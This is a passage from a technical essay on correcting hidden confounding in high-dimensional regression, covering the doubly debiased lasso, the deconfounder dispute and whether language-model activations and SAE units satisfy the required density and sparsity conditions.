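where σ² is the variance of e and σⱼ² is the variance of the part of feature j that neither the confounders nor the other features predict.

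Without trimming, every factor is 1 and the fraction on the right is n/n² = 1/n. This gives the lowest variance that an unbiased linear estimator can achieve in an ordinary regression without confounding. With trimming, S⁴ is never larger than S², so the fraction is at most 1/ΣS². Median trimming leaves half the factors at 1, so ΣS² is at least n/2 and the fraction is at most 2/n. Median trimming therefore at most doubles the variance and makes the interval at most 41% wider.

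Trimming fewer singular values increases the variance less. If the researcher trims only the top 10%, the variance rises by at most 11%. The researcher has to trim more singular values than there are confounders, but does not need to know the exact number of confounders. In simulations with three confounders and 300 samples, trimming only the six largest singular values kept both biases small.

The variance is further above the lowest possible value when there are fewer features than samples. With half as many features as samples, it is two to four times that value, according to Guo and colleagues' formula.

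### Simulations

Guo and colleagues simulated data from the confounding model with q = 3 hidden confounders. Five features had a true coefficient of 1 and the rest had 0. They drew the confounders, the noise, the loadings and the confounders' effects on the outcome from a standard normal distribution. They estimated the first coefficient in 5,000 repetitions of each setting and reported coverage in graphs, without exact percentages.

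In one series of simulations, they fixed n at 300 and p at 1,000 and varied the share of features that each confounder affected from 5% to 100%. The doubly debiased lasso performed well throughout. The ordinary debiased lasso had poor coverage even at 5%, and its coverage worsened as the share rose.

Even 5% is dense enough because it is still 50 features. For a single confounder with loadings of about 1, the formula for b gives each of these features a false weight of about 1/51, or 0.02. The standard error with 300 samples is at least 0.058, so a bias of this size has little effect on coverage.

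Two other series varied n from 50 to 2,000 with 500 features, and p from 100 to 2,000 with 500 samples. The doubly debiased lasso had much better coverage than the ordinary version over a wide range, but its intervals contained the true value too rarely in two situations. When p was much larger than n, the initial estimate was poor and too much penalty bias remained. When n was large relative to p, confounding bias lowered the coverage. More samples do not remove this bias, and it can grow relative to the standard error. A researcher with many prompts and few features could therefore get a narrow interval around the wrong value.

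With uncorrelated features and no confounders, the doubly debiased lasso had about the same bias and coverage as the ordinary debiased lasso, and slightly higher variance. When the features were correlated but b was zero, it had better coverage, because trimming also reduces ordinary correlations between features.

The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the normal distribution with skewed or heavy-tailed ones. None of these distributions resembles that of an SAE unit's activation, which is zero on most inputs. All the simulated data also followed the linear confounding model, so the simulations provide little evidence of how the method performs when that model is wrong.

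### A test on gene expression

Guo and colleagues also applied the method to measurements of the activity of 12,646 genes in the skeletal muscle of 706 people. They predicted the activity of each of several target genes from the activity of all the other genes. The dataset includes 65 variables that serve as proxies for hidden confounders, computed from people's genetic variants and from broad patterns in the gene activity. The researchers could therefore hide these proxies from the method and later use them to check its results.

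On the original data, the doubly debiased lasso gave wider intervals than the ordinary version and found far fewer genes significant. Removing the variation associated with the 65 proxies and rerunning both methods gave much more similar p-values. This is good evidence that confounding caused much of the original difference, since the results would still have differed if the doubly debiased lasso were simply more conservative on any data.

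They also compared each method's list of most significant genes before and after removing the proxies. A method that resists confounding should produce similar lists both times. Averaged over ten target genes, the doubly debiased lasso produced more similar lists than the ordinary version when the lists were long. It showed no large gain for short lists, and every method's top genes changed greatly without the proxies.

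This weak result matters for interpretability, where researchers often study only the few highest-ranked features. Intervals that contain the true coefficient 95% of the time do not guarantee a stable ranking, because the order of the top features depends on small differences between uncertain estimates. The test also measures only stability, and it can't show whether either list was correct because the true coefficients are unknown.

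### Yes-or-no outcomes and thousands of features

The basic method assumes a numerical outcome, such as a toxicity score, but many behaviours are binary, such as whether the model refuses a request. *High-Dimensional Inference for Generalized Linear Models with Hidden Confounding* (2022) develops a debiased estimator for a broader class of models that includes logistic regression, and proves that the estimator is approximately normal in large samples.

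Each interval is valid for a feature the researcher chose in advance. If a researcher instead tests all 16,384 directions in an SAE dictionary like the one Tiwari and colleagues used, and none has an effect, about 819 will still appear significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.7. The corrected test relies on the normal approximation being accurate far out in the tails, where even a small leftover bias can change a p-value considerably.

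*A Decorrelating and Debiasing Approach to Simultaneous Inference for High-Dimensional Confounded Models* (2022) addresses this problem. It explains that the mathematical tools for a single coefficient do not carry over to many at once, because hidden confounding makes the features strongly dependent on one another. The computation also grows with the number of features. A researcher can reuse the initial estimate but has to repeat the second trimming and the second lasso for every feature, or 16,384 times for such a dictionary. The doubly debiased lasso is therefore more practical for a short list of candidates, provided the researcher selects them using separate data.

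## What the dense-confounding assumption requires and where it fails

The doubly debiased lasso gives accurate confidence intervals only if each hidden confounder affects many features and few features affect the outcome. Guo and colleagues state both requirements as inequalities, so we can calculate how large a dataset must be to meet them.

### The density condition

With one confounder, ‖γ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared loadings, measures how strongly it affects the features. With q confounders, the corresponding measure is λ_q, the smallest singular value of the loadings Ψ after removing the column for feature j. The condition for feature j is

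λ_q ≫ max{ M√(qp/n) (log p)^(3/4), √(Mq) p^(1/4) (log p)^(3/8), √(qn log p) }.

The sign ≫ means that the left side must exceed the right by a factor that grows without limit as n and p increase. M bounds the spread of the features' values. With one confounder, squaring each term and dropping M and the logarithms makes the condition much simpler.

| ‖γ‖² must be far above | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| p/n | sampling noise leaves too much shared variation in z, the residual of feature j |
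| √p | the confounder itself leaves too much shared variation in z |
| n | the part of the confounder's effect that the features fail to predict can bias the estimate |

The first two terms come from the lasso that predicts feature j from the other features. Its penalty has to be about √(log p/n) + √(q log p)/λ_q, where the first part allows for sampling noise and the second for the confounders. The lasso can leave z associated with every other feature by as much as this penalty. The confounders also give those features small weights, whose absolute values can add up to about √(qp)/λ_q. The penalty times this sum has to be close to zero, and multiplying it out gives the two terms.

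The third term involves the remainder r, the part of the confounders' effect that no combination of features predicts. In the 100-feature example, r has a variance of 1/101. In the worst case, r is perfectly correlated with z and shifts the estimate by about 1/‖γ‖. This shift is much smaller than the standard error, about 1/√n, only if ‖γ‖² is much larger than n.

The third term has a drastic consequence. If no single loading is very large, the sum of p squared loadings is at most of order p, so λ_q is at most of order √p. The condition then requires

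p ≫ qn log p.

With 1,000 samples and one confounder, 10,000 features are not enough, because n log p is already about 9,200. The condition excludes every dataset with at least as many samples as features.

Guo and colleagues also give a relaxed version for cases where the regression's error term, r + e, is independent of the features and not just uncorrelated with them. The third term then becomes √((sM² + k√n M³) q log p), where s is the number of nonzero entries in column j of the inverse of Cov(E). This count is small if feature j's own variation depends directly on only a few other features. When there are more samples than features, the condition can still hold if p ≫ kqM³√n log p. With 1,000 samples, 10,000 features, one confounder, five active features and M = 1, the right side is about 1,460.

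Independence follows if all the variables are normally distributed. But a confounder may be binary, such as whether a prompt is about politics, and a binary variable is not normally distributed. A researcher studying topics therefore cannot assume that the relaxed version holds.

These inequalities are sufficient for the theory but seem far stricter than the method needs in practice. In the simulations with 300 samples, 1,000 features and three confounders, the squares of the three terms are about 180, 400 and 6,200, even if M is only 1. The square of λ_q was roughly 1,000 when the confounders affected every feature and at most about 50 when each affected 5% of them. The 5% setting falls short of all three terms, yet the intervals still had good coverage. This comparison is rough because an asymptotic condition has no exact threshold, but it suggests that violating the condition is weak evidence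 that the method will fail on data that follow the linear model.

### Why many affected features may not be enough

The condition uses the smallest singular value because confounders can each affect many features and still be hard to tell apart. Suppose politics and anger both have a loading of 1 on the same thousand features, and one extra feature responds only to anger. Anger raises toxicity by 1, and politics has no effect on toxicity. The thousand features reveal the sum of politics and anger almost exactly, but not how much of that sum is anger. Only the extra feature carries information about that, so a regression gives it a false weight of about 1/3. Adding more features that respond equally to both confounders would not remove this false weight.

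The condition also limits feature j's own loadings. If one idle feature in the 100-feature example had a loading of 10 instead of 1, its false weight would rise from 0.0099 to 0.05.

### Sparse effects and the check for spikes

The number of features that affect the outcome must satisfy

k ≪ √n / (M³ log p).

With 1,000 samples, 10,000 features and M = 1, the right side is about 3.4. With 100,000 samples it is about 34, but the strict density condition would then require well over a million features. More samples therefore allow more active features but make the density condition harder to meet.

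The sparsity condition is needed mainly for reasons other than confounding. Guo and colleagues note that earlier work on ordinary regression had shown that a similar condition is necessary for intervals that adapt to an unknown number of nonzero coefficients. Like the density assumption, the condition may be stricter than necessary in practice. The ordinary debiased lasso kept its coverage with 30 nonzero coefficients, even though √n/log p was only about 5.

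A researcher can check part of the density condition informally by plotting the singular values of X in decreasing order. Strong, dense confounders produce a few values far above the rest, called spikes. The gene-expression data had such spikes.

The plot cannot rule out the confounders that cause the most trouble. One that affects five of 10,000 features may not produce a visible spike, but it can give those features large false weights. A spike also does not prove that there is a hidden confounder. If the researcher records several layers, an early feature that drives hundreds of later ones creates the same kind of common pattern, even though that feature is in X and may be part of the mechanism.

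### Two worlds with the same data

Even if the confounding is perfectly dense, that is not enough for the researcher to determine which part of β + b is β. We can see this by comparing two versions of the 100-feature example in which every variable is normally distributed.

| | Direct effect of H on Y | Coefficient of X₁ | Coefficient of each other feature | Variance of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
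| World 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| World 2 | 0 | 1.0099 | 0.0099 | 1.0099 |

In World 1, only one of the 100 features affects the outcome, and H confounds the data. In World 2, all 100 features affect the outcome, and H affects it only through them, so there is no confounding. The features have the same distribution in both worlds, and the outcome has the same variance and the same covariance with every feature. A normal distribution has no other properties that could differ, so no amount of data on X and Y can distinguish the two worlds.

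The example is a special case of a result in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019), which shows that we can change the assumed strength of the confounder and keep the observable data the same by adjusting the coefficients and the noise. In our example, the direct effect of H can be anywhere between −10.1 and 10.1. Over that range, the coefficient of X₁ lies between 0.91 and 1.11, and the other 99 coefficients share a value between −0.09 and 0.11. Dense confounding therefore lets us estimate the large coefficient fairly well, but we cannot tell whether the small ones are zero.

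The doubly debiased lasso resolves the ambiguity by assuming sparsity. Only World 1 has 99 coefficients of exactly zero, so the method targets World 1's coefficients whichever world produced the data. The researcher is therefore assuming that the sparse part is mechanism and the dense part is confounding. If a network produced a behaviour by adding up weak contributions from thousands of features, the correction would remove most of that mechanism.

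An experiment could distinguish the worlds by raising all 100 features by 1, which raises the outcome by 1 in World 1 and by 1.99 in World 2. Raising only one of the 99 features would change the outcome by 0 in World 1 and by 0.0099 in World 2, a difference that is easy to miss.

D'Amour also describes a case in which the ambiguity is much larger. All the causes have equal effects and equal loadings, and both shrink as the number of causes grows, so the sum of squared loadings stays constant. In his numerical example, the true effects, effects almost twice as large, and effects of the opposite sign all fit the data equally well. Adding causes does not reduce the ambiguity. This case violates both assumptions of the doubly debiased lasso, because the confounding never becomes strong and every cause has an effect.

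### Estimating the confounder instead

Latent-factor adjustment, an older approach, estimates the confounder from the top principal components of X and adjusts for it as if it were observed. Wang and Shah explain that recovering the factors this way requires λ_q² to be of order p, a condition called pervasiveness. A weaker confounder may not be among the leading components. Trimming has the advantage of only needing to shrink the confounder's pattern without identifying it.

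Geneticists often test one variant at a time while adjusting for principal components. *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (Grimmer, Knox and Stewart, 2020) shows that this can be biased even if the components capture the confounder perfectly, because the regression leaves out the other variables that matter. Suppose half of the 100 features have an effect of 1. If the researcher estimates the effect of a feature that has none, adjusting only for the first principal component, the error is about 0.5. It stays about that size as the number of features grows, provided half of them still have an effect. When only X₁ has an effect, the error is about 0.01. Here too, the adjustment relies on sparse effects as well as a shared confounder.

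Surrogate variable analysis uses many outcomes instead of one. Leek and Storey introduced it in 2007 for outcomes that were the activity levels of thousands of genes. The researcher regresses each outcome on the observed variables and looks for patterns that the residuals share, such as those from a batch effect. In interpretability, the outcomes could be the activations of many units, with a label such as toxicity as the observed variable. The method would then correct estimates of how units respond to the label, but not estimates of how units affect the reply.

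This approach also needs an assumption to separate real effects from confounding. A common one, described in *G-HIVE* (Lee and Ning, 2025), is that each observed variable's effects across the outcomes are orthogonal to the confounders' effects. If there are only two outcomes and a confounder raises both equally, a variable that raises one by 0.5 would have to lower the other by 0.5, which is hard to believe. The assumption is more plausible with thousands of outcomes if the confounder affects most of them and the variable affects only a few. It is another way of assuming that confounding is dense and real effects are sparse.

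Negative controls, also called proxy variables, come closer to measuring the confounder. A negative control depends on the confounder but has no causal connection with the supposed causes or the outcome. D'Amour cites a result that two such variables can be enough to identify the effects without assuming linearity. Once we know the confounder, one must be independent of the causes and the other must be independent of the outcome. *Multiple Causes* (2019) develops the idea that some of the causes might serve as the second kind.

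D'Amour tested proxies on 15,000 simulated samples with six binary causes. Without proxies, a weak penalty could move the estimated effect anywhere in the range that fit the data. With two proxies, the penalty had almost no influence, but the estimates still varied considerably from sample to sample.

For a language model, one candidate is a separate network that reads the same prompt. Its activations reflect the topic but cannot affect the language model's reply. However, both networks respond to the same words, so their activations would probably remain associated even among prompts on the same topic, which would violate the requirement of independence from the causes.

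### The dispute over the deconfounder

*The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2018) proposed the deconfounder, the best-known attempt to turn factor adjustment into a general method of causal inference. The researcher fits a factor model to the causes, checks how well it predicts held-out causes, and uses it to compute a substitute confounder for each sample. The researcher then estimates the effects of the causes while adjusting for the substitute. The argument is that a confounder affecting several causes makes them depend on one another, so a variable that explains all the dependence must capture the confounder. The method assumes that no hidden confounder affects only one cause.

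D'Amour objected to this argument with an example in which different coefficients fit the same data. A factor model can explain the dependence among the causes perfectly without revealing how strongly the confounder affects the outcome. He then considered the case where the factor model is unique and found a problem whether or not the causes fully reveal the confounder.

If the activations do not reveal the prompt's topic exactly, some uncertainty about this confounder remains after we observe them. Suppose that among prompts with a certain set of activations, 40% are political and 30% get toxic replies. The share that are both could be anything from 0% to 30%, and we cannot narrow that range from the data without further assumptions. If the activations do reveal the topic exactly, the researcher never sees the same activations with a different topic, so there is nothing to compare. D'Amour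 proves that without assumptions about the form of the outcome model, the effects are identifiable only if there is no confounding.

Imai and Jiang address the second case in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019), pointing out that a substitute confounder computed from the causes violates overlap, the requirement that every combination of causes be possible at every value of the confounder. They and D'Amour also praise Wang and Blei's work. In his published *Comment* (2019), D'Amour doubts the deconfounder's point estimates but thinks its account of confounding could help researchers work out the range of effects compatible with the data.

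Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen objected to the logic of the central claim. Wang and Blei (2019) defended the claim in a reply also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*. They accepted that the method reduces bias but increases variance, and they advised against using it when some causes affect others, as in a time series. That advice would rule out using the method on a set of features drawn from several layers of a network, because features in earlier layers affect those in later ones.

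The critics answered with two counterexamples. One, in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020), uses two causes that behave like independent coin flips. Let W be the outcome a sample would have if someone set both causes to fixed values. W is 1 when the two observed causes differ and 0 when they match. Each cause is independent of W and of the other cause, so even an irrelevant variable passes as a substitute confounder. But the two causes together determine W, so they are confounded, and adjusting for the irrelevant variable does not remove the confounding.

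Wang and Blei (2020) replied in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* that the counterexamples break the method's assumptions, which they restated more precisely. There must be a variable that makes the causes independent, contains no superfluous information and accounts for all the confounding of the causes taken together. The causes must also determine its value exactly, which Wang and Blei call pinpointing. An irrelevant coin flip fails this requirement because the causes don't determine its outcome.

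Ogburn and colleagues agreed that the restated assumptions are enough for a factor model to control for confounding, and called this unsurprising. But they argued that the original theorems now fail, because the theorems use the average outcome for a value of the causes paired with a separately chosen value of the confounder. If the causes determine the confounder, most such pairs are impossible. It would be like asking for the average outcome when A = 1 and A² = 10. Wang and Blei had acknowledged in their clarification that pinpointing violates overlap for the full set of causes, and wrote that the theorems therefore rely on further technical assumptions.

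The two sides therefore ended up agreeing more than their exchange suggests. Both accept that many causes can reveal a shared confounder, and that revealing it is not enough to estimate every effect. The linear confounding model avoids the problem of impossible combinations by assuming that H adds the same amount to the outcome whatever the features' values. That assumption is not fully testable, because the combinations needed to test it never occur in the data.

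Grimmer and colleagues compared the factor model with an ordinary regression of the outcome on all the causes. In the linear case, the substitute confounder is a weighted sum of the causes, so the regression already contains it. Adding it again makes the coefficients impossible to estimate without a penalty or added noise. They show that pinpointing requires each confounder's squared loadings to sum to infinity as the number of causes grows, which they relate to dense confounding. But under that condition the perturbation b vanishes, so ordinary regression also approaches the right answer. With any finite number of causes, both methods remain biased.

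They repeated all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers and found that neither method reliably outperformed the other. They also re-examined the original case study, which estimates how individual actors affect film revenue. By both methods' estimates, Stan Lee, the comics writer who makes brief cameos in Marvel films, multiplied revenue more than eightfold and contributed $15.5 billion. Adjusting for each film's budget gave much more reasonable estimates. This is strong evidence against relying on the factor model in that dataset, because a film's budget affects the hiring of many actors and is therefore the kind of shared confounder the model should have captured. In the toxicity example, a researcher who has topic labels should likewise adjust for them directly, even when also using a statistical correction for hidden confounders.

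Trimming is still useful despite these results. Grimmer and colleagues let the number of samples grow first and then the number of causes, so there are always enough samples for ordinary regression. When features outnumber samples, the large combined effect Xb distorts penalised estimates. However, the finding that bias remains with a finite number of causes also applies to the doubly debiased lasso.

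### What instruments would need

Instrumental variables require neither dense confounding nor sparse effects. But the researcher needs at least one instrument per confounded feature, and the instruments must be unrelated to the hidden confounders, affect the outcome only through the features in X, and move those features in sufficiently different ways.

Changes to the prompt rarely qualify as instruments. Replacing "senator" with "gardener" changes many features at once, and some of them may be missing from X. A researcher with access to the network could instead add random amounts to individual features and use those amounts as instruments. But changing the features this way is already an intervention, and it would be simpler to measure its effect on the outcome directly.

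Guo and colleagues also cite results showing that linear instrumental-variable estimators have higher variance than the best possible regression without confounding. Under dense confounding, the doubly debiased lasso can come close to the best possible variance when features outnumber samples and trimming is light.

### Yes-or-no and other nonlinear outcomes

When the outcome is the network's own choice between two tokens, such as True and False, the researcher can keep the linear model by using the log-odds of that choice as the outcome. This is not possible if the only record is a yes-or-no label, such as a judge's verdict on whether a reply is toxic.

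Wang and Shah's method, generalised Lava, covers such labels by passing Xβ + Hφ through a known increasing function f, the link function. It fits two sets of coefficients at once by minimising

loss(β + b) + λ₁ Σ|βⱼ| + λ₂ Σbⱼ²,

where the loss measures how badly the combined coefficients predict the outcome. The absolute-value penalty suits a few large effects, and the squared penalty suits many small ones. With a linear outcome, the method is equivalent to shrinking the large singular values of X, by a different rule from the trim transform, and then fitting a lasso.

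Wang and Shah show how the penalties divide each combined coefficient. If its absolute value is at most the cutoff λ₁/(2λ₂), the whole coefficient goes into b. If it is larger, an amount equal to the cutoff goes into b and the rest goes into β. With a cutoff of 0.05, for example, the method treats a coefficient of 0.03 as confounding and divides one of 1.01 into an effect of 0.96 and a confounding part of 0.05. The method classifies a feature's weight by its size, which makes the assumption behind World 1 explicit.

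The density requirement is weaker than pervasiveness, which requires λ_q² to be of order p. Here, λ_q² must be at least of order p(log p/n)^(1/6) or p^(5/6), whichever is larger. With 10,000 features and 1,000 samples, the larger is about 4,600, compared with 10,000 under pervasiveness, so the improvement is modest at that size. The number of confounders must stay fixed, and the sparsity condition is at least as strict as k ≪ √n/log p. Under these conditions, the error in β shrinks at the same rate as it would without confounding.

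The theory also assumes that log p is small compared with n^(1/7). Taken literally, this assumption would require more than five million samples for 10,000 features. Wang and Shah say they use it mainly to simplify the analysis, and the method gave encouraging results in their simulations. The best value of λ₂ depends on the unknown strength of the confounding, so they choose it by cross-validation.

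Generalised Lava estimates coefficients but doesn't give confidence intervals. Wang and Shah use it to build a test of whether one chosen variable is associated with the outcome after accounting for the other features and the hidden confounders. A researcher could use the test to check whether one unit matters for a yes-or-no behaviour, provided f is right both for the behaviour and for a second model that predicts the unit from the other features.

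Other methods handle yes-or-no outcomes by using many such outcomes measured on each sample. Lee and Ning's method assumes a known link function, no more features than samples, and the orthogonality condition described above. That condition removes the bias in the linear case, but some bias remains when the outcome is nonlinear. This remaining bias shrinks as the number of features grows but can still be larger than the sampling error. Lee and Ning therefore construct intervals for an approximation to the true coefficients, so a 95% interval may contain the true coefficient less than 95% of the time.

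All the nonlinear methods so far assume that the features depend linearly on the confounders. *Inference on Generalized Latent Variable Models with High-Dimensional Responses and Covariates* (Ouyang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its algorithm alternates between estimating the features' sparse effects and estimating the hidden variables, then debiases the result. It can handle more features than samples, but the researcher has to know the number of hidden variables and record many outcomes for each sample. The method suits the paper's application, an international school test in which each student answers many questions. A researcher studying a single behaviour, such as refusal, could not use it because each prompt has only one outcome.

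If the link function is unknown, a researcher can use a single-index model, which assumes only that the outcome is some function of noise and one weighted sum of the features and confounders. Shi, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional inference for single-index model with latent factors*, replace each outcome with its rank, estimate the confounders by principal components, and compute debiased intervals from a linear regression. Using ranks makes the method resistant to outliers. The method recovers the coefficients only up to a common scale, so a researcher can compare features but cannot say how much changing one would change the outcome.

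The method requires pervasive confounders. It also assumes a form of symmetry that holds for normal distributions but is doubtful for SAE units, because they are often zero. Ranking the outcome adds nothing when the outcome is yes or no, because there are only two ranks. The method then amounts to a linear regression that predicts the original label and adjusts for principal components.

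## Whether learned representations meet the assumption

The assumptions behind the doubly debiased lasso are plausible for gene measurements. Language model activations meet some of them only partly and violate others.

### How concentrated activations are

Language model activations usually have some dominant directions, which appear as spikes among the singular values, but how much they dominate varies greatly. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) compares how evenly the variance of activations is spread across dimensions in eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The variance was much more concentrated in Qwen-3B than in Mistral-7B, although the two were about equally accurate on a reasoning benchmark. In all eight models, the variance became more concentrated in the middle layers.

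*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 principal components accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance in activations with about 5,000 dimensions. The activations came from six models given 200 prompts for six simple tasks, such as naming antonyms or capital cities. The prompts shared one format, which probably made their activations more alike than those from ordinary text. The small sample also contributes to this concentration, because activations from 200 prompts have at most 199 principal components, and 30 of them would hold at least 15% of the variance even if it were spread evenly.

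Models can differ greatly in how many components account for their variance. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two components account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Models whose activations grow gradually from layer to layer, such as Llama-3-8B, need hundreds of components at every depth.

The theory also assumes that the spectrum, the list of variances along the principal components (called eigenvalues), has a few large values and then a sudden drop. *Compression Hacking* (2025) describes a slightly different pattern, in which the leading eigenvalues decay exponentially and are followed by a long, nearly flat tail. A gradual decay suggests many shared factors of decreasing strength, but the theory requires that there be few confounders and that even the weakest be strong.

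### Spikes from the first token

The largest spikes have little to do with content. Most language models read a special marker before the text itself, and in many of them the activation vector at this first token becomes enormous. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, ran six models on 7,500 maths problems and found that the vector's length typically jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in an early layer. They prove that the largest singular value σ₁ of one text's activations satisfies

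σ₁² ≥ F + αR,

where F is the squared length of the first token's vector, R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others align with the first. If 99 ordinary tokens have length 1 and the first has length 1,000, the top component holds at least 99.99% of the total.

An ablation confirmed the cause. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers removed the first layer's MLP output at the first token only. An entropy measure of how evenly the components share the total then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5, whereas it normally drops to 0.02. (*Model Internal Sleuthing* found no very large activations in the same model, perhaps because it measured different tokens.)

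This spike cannot represent the topic, because the jump happens at the same layer whatever the input, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's activations then point in almost the same direction for every text. A researcher who pools tokens from many texts will see a huge spike that reflects only whether a token comes first, and can remove it by leaving out the first token of each text.

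Averaging activations over tokens is riskier. If the first token's activation has norm 1,000, it adds a vector of norm 20 to the average of a 50-token prompt but only 10 to the average of a 100-token prompt. Prompt length then becomes a strong, dense factor in the data, and it confounds the analysis if longer prompts also produce more of the behaviour.

### Position, frequency and topic

Even when the first token is excluded, some dominant directions seem to reflect something other than topic. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that dimensions with unusually large values make the model more likely to predict frequent tokens.

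Topic leaves a moderate common pattern in activations. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a model to split each activation of Gemma-2-2B into a part that it could predict from earlier tokens and a part that was new. The predictable part changes slowly and follows the events of a story, so we would expect it to contain topic. It made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by vector length but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the new part explained about 65%. Much of the predictable part's length is presumably a constant offset, which a regression removes by subtracting each feature's mean.

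Averaging over a prompt's tokens would strengthen the topic pattern. Suppose the slow part has variance 0.14 and stays constant through a prompt, while the new part has variance 0.65 and is independent from token to token. After averaging 100 tokens, the new part's variance falls to 0.0065, so the slow part makes up about 96% of the remaining variance. Data with one averaged row per prompt are therefore more exposed to dense confounding than single-token data, but they also come closer to meeting the correction's assumption.

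A researcher can check what a spike represents. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits the activation of text c at position t into four parts:

activation = overall mean + position part + context part + remainder.

The position part is the average over all texts at position t, and the context part is the average over all positions in text c, each minus the overall mean. If a leading component varies mainly with the position part, the researcher can add token position to the regression as an observed variable. If it varies mainly with the context part, topic is a more plausible explanation, though style or language would produce the same result.

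### What trimming would remove

Trimming changes X and Y in the same way, so it does not erase the effect of a single feature that varies along a dominant direction. In the 100-feature example, X₁ keeps its coefficient of 1. But trimming does suppress an effect spread across many features in the same proportions as a dominant direction. Whether this matters depends on what networks store in those directions.

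Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested this for grammar. They found the 10% of directions with the highest variance and the 10% with the lowest in the matrix that converts a model's final activations into next-token scores. They then trained probes to identify 13 parts of speech from each set. In six of eight models, probes on the high-variance directions were more accurate, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In the other two, both Qwen 2.5 models, probes on the low-variance directions were more accurate, by 1.4 and 1.9 points.

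These differences are small compared with the accuracy lost by using either set alone. Probes on each set reached 51% to 64% accuracy, while probes on all the directions reached 78% to 86%. Information about parts of speech is therefore spread across the whole spectrum, and removing the top directions would not cleanly separate grammar from meaning.

The same study found that directions for 27 word-level concepts, such as male versus female, lie disproportionately in the low-variance part of the output matrix. If activation data had the same structure, trimming would leave most of the signal for such concepts intact. But trimming uses the directions in which the recorded features vary, and these can differ from the directions of the output matrix, which Acharya and colleagues list as a limitation. *Compression Hacking* analyzes the covariance of the representations themselves and reaches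 nearly the opposite view, describing the leading components as the model's core semantic information and the tail as noise.

Networks seem to use some high-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues split each concept's steering vector into parts and added them to the activations separately. In Gemma-2-2B, the high-variance part raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 4.8%, compared with 1.8% for the low-variance part. The high-variance part also raised perplexity more in two Llama models, but not in Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B. The researchers chose which steering strengths to emphasise after seeing the results, so the size of the difference is less reliable than its direction.

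*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives a clearer example of useful information in the leading components. It studies language models on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states and emit a visible symbol at each step. Predicting the next symbol well requires a probability for each hidden state, together called a belief. Probes recovered most of the available information about the correct belief from the top 64 to 128 principal components. With 2,000 samples and at least as many features, median trimming would shrink the top 1,000 singular values, including those of all these components.

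### The conditions in numbers

The table applies the density and sparsity conditions to typical interpretability datasets. It assumes three confounders, five active features and s = 10, and sets M and all other constants to 1. The ceiling, √p, is the greatest strength a single confounder could have if every feature has variance 1.

| Dataset | Ceiling | Strength needed, strict condition | Strength needed, relaxed condition | Active features must be far below |
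|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 SAE units, 2,000 prompts | 128 | 241 | 82 | 4.6 |
| 16,384 SAE units, 200 prompts | 128 | 86 | 86 | 1.5 |
| 4,096 raw activations, 100,000 tokens | 64 | 1,580 | 199 | 38 |

These figures are orders of magnitude only, since the theory requires the confounders to exceed the needed strength by a large but unspecified factor.

With 2,000 prompts, the strict condition cannot be met. The relaxed condition is below the ceiling, but it assumes that the regression's error is independent of the features, which a binary topic generally violates. The assumed five active features also exceed the limit of 4.6. With 200 prompts, the strict condition falls below the ceiling, but the sparsity condition allows only one active feature, or possibly two. For raw activations, 100,000 tokens are far too many relative to the number of features, and both the strict and relaxed conditions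 fail.

The true ceiling is lower when there are several confounders, because they share the features' variance. The weakest of three can have a strength of at most √(p/3), or 74 for the SAE. The strict requirement reaches its minimum of 81 at about 226 prompts, so no sample size satisfies it for this dictionary with three confounders. With one confounder, the minimum is about 47, below the ceiling of 128.

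Real spectra lower the limit further because the squared strength of the third confounder cannot exceed the variance of the third principal component. If that component accounts for 2.5% of the variance of 4,096 raw activations, the strength is at most √(0.025 × 4,096), or about 10.

Simulations by Guo and colleagues showed that the intervals can still be correct when these conditions fail, but the simulated samples were independent of one another.

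Tokens from the same text are not independent. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the next token's activation. Some of this is expected by chance, since 500 random vectors would account for about 22% of the variance in a model with 2,304 dimensions. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that after an individual SAE feature activates, its signal remains in the activations of later tokens. Earlier features also improve the reconstruction of later tokens unless the researchers shuffle them.

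Such dependence makes the standard errors too small. Suppose each document supplies 100 tokens, and both the feature and the regression's error have a correlation of 0.5 between any two tokens in the same document. The variance of the estimate is then about 1 + 99 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 26, times what the formula gives, so the interval should be about five times as wide. Sampling one token per document avoids the problem but reduces n to the number of documents.

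### Activations that are mostly zero

The published spectra mostly describe raw activations, but a researcher who uses SAE units as features needs the spectrum of the units. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes one summary of it, the effective rank of the matrix that records how often pairs of units are active together. A low effective rank means that a few combinations of units dominate, as they would if a few strong factors affected many units.

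Strong dense confounding is harder to achieve with SAE units because they fire rarely. If 100 of 16,384 units are active at each token, the average unit fires on 0.6% of tokens. Suppose half of all prompts are political, and a unit fires at a constant strength on 2% of the political prompts and on no others. Its correlation with the topic is only 0.10, because it doesn't fire on most political prompts. If every unit fired on 2% of one kind of prompt, political or non-political, and never on the other, the confounder's strength would be 0.10 × √16,384, or about 13.

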